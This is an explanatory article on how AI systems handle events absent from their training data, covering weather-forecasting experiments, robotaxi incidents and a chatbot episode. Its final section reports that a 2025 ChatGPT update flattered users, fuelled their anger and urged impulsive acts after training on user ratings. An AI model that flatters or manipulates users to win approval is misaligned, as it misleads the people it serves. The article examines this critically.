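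In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa, according to a *SIAM News* article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random-cut models predicted a pressure below 970 hPa, although about a day late. All 255 forecasts from the weak-storm models had Lee weakening at first and then strengthening very slowly, and none predicted a pressure below 980 hPa over five days.

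The other storms showed the same pattern. When the researchers started the forecasts a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the weak-storm models had some skill for about a day. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa. When they started the forecasts a day after a storm had passed 988 hPa, the weak-storm models predicted that it would weaken towards the pressures in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

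The full and random-cut models forecast these storms about equally well, so losing a quarter of the data did not cause the failure. Both also underestimated the storms' strength somewhat. This may be partly because strong storms are rare in the data and because squared-error training can smooth forecasts.

### A failure with no warning

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the weak-storm models were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, since a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. A weak-storm model could therefore have forecast a hurricane's path well while getting its strength badly wrong.

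Such an underestimate is a false negative, a forecast of a moderate storm when a devastating one is coming. Sun and colleagues call it the worst type of error for decisions such as whether to evacuate. An unnecessary evacuation wastes time and money, but people who stay through a Category 5 storm may die.

All 255 weak-storm forecasts for Hurricane Lee made the same mistake, so they didn't show the disagreement that forecasters often treat as a sign of uncertainty. The researchers caused some of this agreement by shrinking the differences between the starting conditions to a tenth of their original size, but the five models also agreed with each other despite being trained separately.

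Checking for unfamiliar inputs would have caught only some of the failures. If a forecast started after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, its input was outside the range of tropical pressures in the training data, and even a simple pressure check could have flagged it. If the forecast started a day earlier, the tropical pressures in its input were still within that range. The storm moved outside the range only later, and an early warning has to be issued before then.

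### Learning from another ocean

The training data for the weak-storm models still included many pressures below 988 hPa, because the researchers removed snapshots with pressures that low only if the low pressure was in the tropics. Mid-latitude storms, such as winter storms in the North Atlantic, often have central pressures below 988 hPa, but training on these examples did not help the models with tropical cyclones.

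Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences between tropical cyclones and middle-latitude storms. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and its winds are strongest near the centre. Middle-latitude storms draw theirs from temperature differences between air masses, and their winds are arranged differently. In the tropics, wind speed rises clearly as pressure drops below 1,000 hPa. In the middle latitudes the link is much weaker, and very low pressure often occurs with light winds. The training data therefore contained the low pressures but not the combination of pressure, wind and other conditions found in a strong tropical cyclone, a gap similar to the one in the photo collection with camels only in deserts.

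Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong Pacific storms predicted that all 13 Pacific test storms would strengthen, and many of their pressure forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13, they did about as well as the full models. Models trained without strong Atlantic storms also forecast Atlantic storms much better than the weak-storm models did, although there were only four test storms. The transfer between oceans surprised the researchers because the inputs contain clues to location, such as the effects of mountains, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

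The transfer was incomplete, and both sets of models did worse than the full models. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may have had too few strong storms to learn from. This is plausible for the models trained without strong Pacific storms, which made up about half of the strong-storm data. It is less convincing for those trained without strong Atlantic storms, which made up only about 9%. Some of what a model needs to know about Atlantic storms may be specific to the Atlantic.

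A follow-up by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), distinguishes the two ways a model might forecast a locally unprecedented event. *Extrapolation* means learning from weaker events in the same place, and *translocation* means learning from equally strong events elsewhere that work in a similar way. The paper applies this distinction to the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square around the city. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm.

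Google DeepMind's GraphCast model forecast a peak of 55 mm of rain five days before the Dubai storm. The researchers found many similar storms from other parts of the Northern Hemisphere in GraphCast's training data, some with more rain, and they think the model learned from these. They also found that its rain forecast for Dubai drew on conditions as far away as the Atlantic and the Pacific, so its design at least allows distant regions to influence local forecasts.

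This is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment, because the researchers did not retrain GraphCast without the other storms, which would have been very expensive. Another model, FuXi, had the same kind of examples in its training data, but its five-day forecast peaked below 33 mm, so relevant examples elsewhere are not always enough. GraphCast also did poorly on the hemisphere's most extreme rainstorms, for which few or no stronger examples exist anywhere.

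### A test of the physics

A model that had learned the laws behind weak storms might be able to apply them to strong ones. Sun and colleagues checked one such law, the *gradient-wind balance*, which holds approximately in tropical cyclones above the layer of air nearest the ground:

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

*Z* is the height at which the air has a given pressure, *r* is the distance from the storm's centre, *V* is the speed of the wind circling the centre, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *f* is the strength of the effect of the Earth's rotation at a given latitude. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, which balances the outward effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. For a storm at 20° latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second 50 km from the centre requires *Z* to rise by about 5.4 metres for every kilometre outward, almost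 all of it to balance the circular motion.

The researchers calculated the wind that would balance each forecast's pressure pattern and compared it with the wind in the forecast. In ERA5 the two matched at all distances from the storm's centre. In the forecasts they did not match within about 200 km of the centre, and the full models did no better than the weak-storm models. The full models could therefore forecast Category 5 storms fairly well without reproducing this balance near the centre.

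Both groups violated the balance, so the violation can't explain why only one of them failed. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the lack of comparably strong storms in the training data. They add that forcing a model to obey the balance might not improve its forecasts of gray swans.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, report a more encouraging result with newer models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one. After adjusting for overall errors in the strength of forecast tropical cyclones, they found that two of the models reproduced the relationship between strongest wind and lowest pressure seen in the reference data. This is a looser test than the gradient-wind balance, which must hold at each distance from the centre. The models' training data also included strong cyclones, so the result does not show whether they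 could have learned the relationship from weak ones.

### How far the result extends

Within the experiment, the evidence about cause is strong. The models had the same design and training procedure, and the weak-storm and random-cut sets were the same size, so the main difference was whether the data included strong tropical storms. Comparing weather models from two companies could not isolate the cause this way, because their designs and training would also differ.

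However, the deletion may have biased the remaining data. For technical reasons, the researchers also had to delete the two snapshots before each one that fell below 988 hPa. The storms left in the weak-storm set at, say, 990 hPa were therefore only those that did not cross the threshold in the next 12 hours. A model could learn that storms stop strengthening at about that pressure, and the random cut does not control for this. A natural record has a milder form of the same bias. No storm in it exceeded the strongest one, but usually only a few came close, so there is less evidence for a false limit. The experiment might therefore exaggerate how abruptly forecasts go wrong at the edge of a natural record.

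The experiment also covers only one model and one hazard. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it was the first leading AI weather model that outsiders could train, and it needed much less computing power to train than newer ones. They expect other models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but they did not test this. They also accept that models might learn to forecast some other kinds of extreme weather from weaker examples.

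*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes similar evidence from a much simpler system. A 2019 experiment by Scher and Messori used the Lorenz-63 equations, a chaotic system with three variables. A neural network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on all of its behaviour, but did very badly on any part left out of its training. Messori and colleagues also note that there are few independent tests of newer models on record-breaking events, especially for models that produce a range of possible forecasts.

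The closest thing to a contrary result in 2026 comes from StormGen, a rainfall model. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) withheld 96 of the most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training, and it still generated storms beyond the cut-off. But they had instructed it to continue each storm as an extreme one, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere alone whether a storm would become extreme.

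## How AI forecasts did on record-breaking weather

Researchers can also test AI models on never-seen events without deleting any data, by waiting for the weather to break records set during a model's training period. Two studies did this and reached opposite conclusions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that a physics-based model beat leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that newer AI models beat a physics-based system on record heat. The studies tested different kinds of forecast, and both results depend on which reconstruction of past weather the forecasts are scored against.

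### A win for physics

Zhang and colleagues divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 weather reconstruction from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond these in 2018 or 2020 counted as a new record. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. There were far fewer independent events than records, because they checked each cell twice a day and a single heatwave covering a thousand cells for three days could add thousands of records.

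The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They were compared with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF, which calculates the weather from physical equations. Over all of 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES was better at nearly every lead time, and the gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days.

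The AI models also forecast too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if each model's forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme local value in its training data. HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, whereas physical equations still apply when the weather breaks a record.

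### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on days when a record was broken rewards exaggeration. Someone who predicts record heat every day will be right on every day that brings it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a part the forecaster knows and a part nobody can know. Both parts follow bell curves centred on zero, with a variance of 1/3 for the known part and 2/3 for the unknown part. The best forecast is the known part, and a deliberately bad one always adds 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the best forecast has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the bad one 6.96. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the bad forecast has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

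Even the best forecast in this example shows the pattern that Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of a ceiling. When the outcome is *y*, the best forecast averages *y*/3, so it falls short by 2*y*/3 on average. That is 1.33 for an outcome of 2, and 2 for an outcome of 3. The shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome because much of a very high outcome usually comes from the part nobody could know. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the April study in *Beyond the record* and prove a general version of it.

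Zhang and colleagues checked for this dilemma in three ways. They reported errors over all days, which would expose a model that constantly forecast extremes. They compared *precision*, the share of forecast records that happened, with *recall*, the share of actual records that the model forecast, and HRES had the better combination of the two. They also selected cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES again had smaller errors.

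These checks make it unlikely that HRES did better simply because its forecasts were too extreme. They do not show that the AI models' forecasts have a ceiling, because the analysis of growing errors still selected days by their outcome. The contrast with HRES is better evidence of a ceiling, since its forecasts were tested on days selected the same way.

### An average against a single simulation

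Wessel and colleagues object that the April study compared two different kinds of forecast. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES each give a single value. Training pushes the first three towards the conditional mean, or average outcome, while the HRES value comes from one simulation of the weather. Suppose tomorrow has an even chance of reaching 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. A perfect forecast of the average would be 39°C, which is below the record, while a single simulation would predict a record half the time.

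This explains why the AI models forecast too few records. In the example from Lerch and colleagues, 5% of outcomes exceed 1.64, but the best forecast exceeds that value only about 0.2% of the time. Random draws from the correct distribution would exceed it 5% of the time.

The objection does not by itself explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. A random simulation contains no extra information about which days will be extreme, and it adds random error. In the same example, a random simulation's mean squared error on the highest 5% of outcomes would be about 2.79, compared with 2.12 for the average. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information or a more favourable scoring method. Wessel and colleagues report that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's other simulations in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a random simulation would be above it roughly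 half the time.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, removed the mismatch by converting each model's single values for 2020 into probabilities, using the outcomes that had followed similar values from the same model. After this conversion, the AI models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, were more informative about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. But the method fitted the probabilities to the same outcomes it scored them on, so it measures the information the forecasts contained, which may be more than a forecaster could have extracted at the time.

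### Scoring probabilities

A *probabilistic* forecast gives the probabilities of a range of outcomes. Weather centres usually produce one by running an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different simulations. If 10 of 50 simulations exceed a record, the forecast probability of breaking it is 20%. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with records, because these models learn from the same past weather.

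Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts of record heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They compared ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of observed records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every member of the physics ensemble had forecast 12 hours earlier, but the AI forecasts gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

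These percentages count only records that happened, so they too can look better when a model exaggerates. A statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble missed only 9–16% of records, but three days ahead it forecast about 39% more records than occurred.

The *Brier score* penalizes false alarms as well as missed events. For one forecast it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is averaged over all cases, and lower is better. Suppose a weather pattern brings a heat record on one day in ten, and a forecaster gives the same probability every time the pattern appears.

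| Forecast probability | Score on a record day | Score on another day | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

On record days alone, the forecaster who always says 100% looks perfect. Over all days, the correct probability of 10% gives the best score.

In forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% lower than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. The statistical correction, a fairly simple adjustment, lowered the physics ensemble's score by 14%, which is more than half of WeatherNext 2's advantage. This suggests that much of the physics ensemble's weakness came from regular, correctable errors.

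### Which version of the weather is true

Both studies needed a value for the actual temperature in every cell, including cells without a weather station. Two sources are ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which each HRES forecast starts. Both combine observations with a physics-based model, but they often differ on which temperatures were records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

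In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, as is common practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar test on a coarser grid. They used the same ERA5 records for every model and changed only the data used to measure the errors. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of forecasts two days ahead in 2020.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against ECMWF analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against ECMWF analysis (m/s) |
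|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES moves from last place to first when the reference changes. If each model were scored against its own reference, HRES's error would be 0.87 and the AI models' about 1.4, so the choice of reference data could explain the April result on heat. For wind, HRES has the smallest error with either reference, so the choice can't explain that result.

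In another test, Zhang and colleagues scored HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same reference, ECMWF's analysis. HRES again scored best, even though GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned the operational GraphCast on data that included the test years. But that analysis is HRES's own, so the comparison may have favoured HRES.

The October result on heat also depends on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's analysis for their main comparison, and Google had fine-tuned the AI models on that analysis. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Against observations from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models kept their lead, but it was much smaller than in the main comparison. WeatherNext 2 had a 10% better Brier score than the physics ensemble for records three days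 ahead and a 19% better one half a day later. At the stations, 50–52% of records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

### Wind and tropical cyclones

Temperature varies smoothly from place to place, which makes it easier to forecast than the strongest winds in a storm. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble on record-breaking weather from 2022. Measured against ERA5, all four forecast heat and cold better than the physics ensemble at the record threshold. Three also forecast wind better, but two of these lost their advantage on the more extreme wind records at longer lead times. The fourth, a small model called GenCast-mini, scored 29% worse than the physics ensemble on wind records two days ahead.

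About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, and it makes people more likely to trust a warning, but it is weaker evidence that the model can forecast unprecedented heat than improvement in cases where a record was broken would be.

In the tropical-cyclone study by Chalumeau and colleagues, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave more probability to storms' true positions than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. This gives some support to the claim that probabilistic AI models can outperform physics-based models in extreme weather. However, FGN's strongest winds were too weak, and the physics ensemble's were closer to ECMWF's analysis, which fits the April study's finding on wind.

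The cyclone study is weak evidence about never-seen events because it selected storms that had reached hurricane strength rather than storms that broke records. Errors in the training data could also explain the weak winds more simply than a failure to extrapolate. Cyclones are too weak in ERA5, the main training data, so a model could learn the same error even from many similar storms.

Other comparisons also find that AI models are better at predicting when and where an event will happen than how strong it will be. In December 2022, a cold front over the US High Plains lowered temperatures by more than 34°C in 12 hours. According to Messori and colleagues, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than operational physics models three to four days ahead, but did not reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. Their review of 73 comparisons favours physics models on record-breaking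 events, although almost all of that evidence concerns AI models that give a single forecast rather than a range. The review left out preprints, including the one by Wessel and colleagues.

The advantage on heat may not extend to every AI model or lead time either. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models 10 to 15 days ahead. Most underestimated peak heat, and ECMWF's physics model predicted a larger share of the extremes than any of them.

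### How new is a local record?

Both studies defined a record separately for each place and month. A temperature of 25°C could be a March record in a town that reaches 35°C every July. The United Kingdom first reached 40°C in July 2022, but that temperature was already common in much of India. A model trained on the whole world might forecast a local record by translocation, as FourCastNet partly did when it drew on strong storms from another ocean. Success on such records doesn't show that the model could forecast heat unlike any in its training data.

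WeatherNext 2's training data may already have included local weather more extreme than some of the records in the October study. Wessel and colleagues defined records using data up to 2017, but the model's training data ran through 2021, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. It could have included a hotter day in the same place between 2018 and 2021.

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only values more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2021. GenCast-mini, whose training data ended in 2018, still beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference. This is the clearest evidence here that an AI model can give useful forecasts beyond the local range of its training data.

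They also looked at temperatures that beat the old record by at least twice the usual year-to-year variation in that month's maximum. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores were 55–62% better than the physics ensemble's. But only 28 observed cases were that extreme, and some may have belonged to the same heatwave. Much of the AI ensembles' lead came from false alarms by the physics ensemble, which forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred.

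The April study remains good evidence that the single-valued AI models it tested underestimated record winds. The October studies give good reason to think that a model trained only on past weather can still beat physics-based models on record heat, and the April study does not rule this out. None of these studies tested heat without precedent anywhere in the training data. To test how much a model depends on similar examples, Wessel and colleagues point to experiments like the one that removed strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. For heat, that would mean removing comparable heatwaves from every part of the world.

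## Incident reports from driverless cars and chatbots

Weather models can be tested against thousands of broken records a year. Developers of driverless cars have much less evidence to work with, because deaths are rare per mile even with human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher.

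### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock worked the 3/*n* rule backwards. They looked for the distance *n*, in miles, at which a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a death-free record:

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance, and any death along the way would increase the distance required. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take far more driving, about 8.8 billion miles, with some 96 deaths expected along the way. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety through test driving alone.

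Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the same as the distance in the first calculation, but the company says it is still too short to report a separate result for deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, and a number that small varies a lot by chance.

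The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). The comparison leaves out freeways and combines many versions of the software, but neither is likely to explain differences this large.

An average over all those miles reveals little about very rare situations. Suppose the cars failed every time they met a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles. The fleet would have met it about three times, and even if each failure injured someone, those failures would make up less than 2% of its injury crashes. Investigating single incidents can reveal more about such situations.

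### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the design of Uber's software "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

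The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then kept switching the label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change it discarded its record of where she had been, which it needed to work out where she was going. It therefore predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

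Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The human operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and hit the woman at about 39 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors.

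People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so this was a never-seen event only in the sense that the software's design did not account for it. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company's incident record would not have pointed to the problem either, because anyone extrapolating from it would have predicted another rear-end collision. The record listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The other four were collisions with a bollard and a parked car, and two cases of vandalism by passers-by.

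### A pedestrian under the car

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 ended the robotaxi service of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who had stopped in the road, and she ended up in the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet.

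The software had classified the crash as a side impact, although the pedestrian was under the car. Cruise said that this led the car to pull over, which is normally a precaution to clear the road, instead of making an emergency stop. It said a mapping error also contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane. The company recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Its recall notice to the NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, described the situation the software had mishandled as a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path of ...".

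Cruise staff told investigators that it was unrealistic to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian in such a crash, and called the scenario, among other things, an "insane hypothetical". But *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its own predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software did not consider collisions between other road users. The car could also have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her should need permission from remote staff before it moves.

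Whether anyone could have prepared for this crash therefore depends on how specifically it is described. A pedestrian being thrown from one car under another is very unusual, but a car failing to detect someone it has just hit is much easier to plan for. A rule written for that more general case would have covered this crash.

Two general rules did limit the harm. The car had lost track of the pedestrian but still braked because something unidentified was in its way. Later, one wheel began to spin against her body, and the car stopped when it detected the loss of traction. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Neither response required the software to identify what had happened, so rules of this kind can help in situations that nobody has described.

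### A third of a city without traffic lights

Waymo had prepared for broken traffic lights by having its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The company had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

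The missing situation was many dark traffic signals at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, nobody waits long, but if 30 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, a car that asks for help has 300 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. A test at one dark junction, or at a hundred on different days, would not reveal this. One cause produces many demands at once, which is also why insurers worry about a shared AI model.

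Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests began to far exceed the usual number. Waymo suspended the service about 5:55 p.m. Its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and in over 96% of cases they eventually drove on by themselves.

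The harm came from other people having to work around the cars. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. These incidents may not appear in Waymo's safety statistics, which count crashes.

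Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to notify its cars of a regional power outage. These changes should help in the next blackout. They may help less in another event that triggers help requests from hundreds of cars at once, such as an earthquake, unless Waymo also has enough staff or the cars need help less often.

Uber's one-second delay, Cruise's pullover and Waymo's confirmation checks were meant to make the cars safer. Each was reasonable in the conditions its designers expected but caused harm in others. These cases suggest that developers should test the precautions themselves under unusual conditions, though three well-known failures can't show how often precautions cause harm.

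### Recalls in 2026

Several driverless-car problems reported in 2026 involved situations that any learner driver knows about. In June, Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In November the company issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recalls came days after California barred the cars from its freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

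Developers do not always fix a fault once they have found it. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with their lights flashing. On 6 November 2026 the NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software.

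That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the fix failed. The period after the fix was almost a year long, and the fleet was growing. If the cars met ten times as many school buses after the fix as before it, twice as many incidents would mean that the rate had fallen by 80%. Nobody can tell whether the rate fell without a count of all the buses the cars met, including those they stopped for.

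### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

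OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and user trial, and released it. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

The user trial may even have counted flattery in the update's favor, because people often enjoy it. The update's training had the same weakness, because it had begun to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this weakened another training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. More participants wouldn't solve the problem, because a measure of what users like can't reveal a harm that they enjoy.

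Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already documented sycophancy in five AI assistants in 2023, and had found that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI had also discussed the risk internally. It could have run a simple test: ask a model the same question several times, state a different opinion each time, and see whether the answer changes to match. The release tests did not cover sycophancy even though it was a known risk, much as Uber's design did not account for pedestrians away from crosswalks.

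OpenAI should have listened to its testers in this case, and the company later said as much. But the episode doesn't show how reliable testers' doubts are in general. Judging that would require knowing how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless, and there were few updates to compare. Willison (2025) relays OpenAI's statement that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch.

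### What the reports leave out

A good incident report can prove that a gap existed and trace how it led to harm, sometimes to within a fraction of a second, but it can't show how common such gaps are. To estimate that, an analyst needs the number of failures and the number of chances to fail, and incident databases have poor data on both.

American companies have to report crashes involving driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but they don't have to report how many miles the cars drove. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and other companies do not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but points out that the other companies' crash rates can't be known without their mileage (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

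Failures are hard to count even when a company discloses them. The SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled during the blackout, but Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, so the figure must refer to stops, not cars. Waymo also says that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, so dividing 1,593 stops by 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate.

Companies also have reasons to say little. On the morning after the Cruise crash, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. When Cruise then met regulators, it played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but its staff did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. A law firm that Cruise hired found no proof that the company meant to deceive regulators. Waymo at first claimed that its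 data on the blackout stops were confidential, and later declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote workers it had for each car. Willison called OpenAI's first statement on sycophancy "relatively thin" before the company published the fuller one.

All four failures were also hard to hide, since they involved a death, a serious injury, blocked streets and a chatbot used by millions of people. If a chatbot encourages one person to make a bad decision, there may never be a report. The unreported cases are therefore likely to differ from the reported ones, as with floods that destroy the gauges meant to record them.

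Hindsight also makes the missing test look obvious after an incident. If engineers could think of 10,000 strange situations, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given year, on average one of them would occur each year. Whichever it was, critics could ask why nobody had tested for it. The engineers may not have been careless, because they had no way of knowing which of the 10,000 to test first. It is fairer to ask whether anyone had identified the problem as likely beforehand. For sycophancy the answer is clearly yes, and pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk are too common to count as a strange situation, but the Cruise crash is harder to judge.

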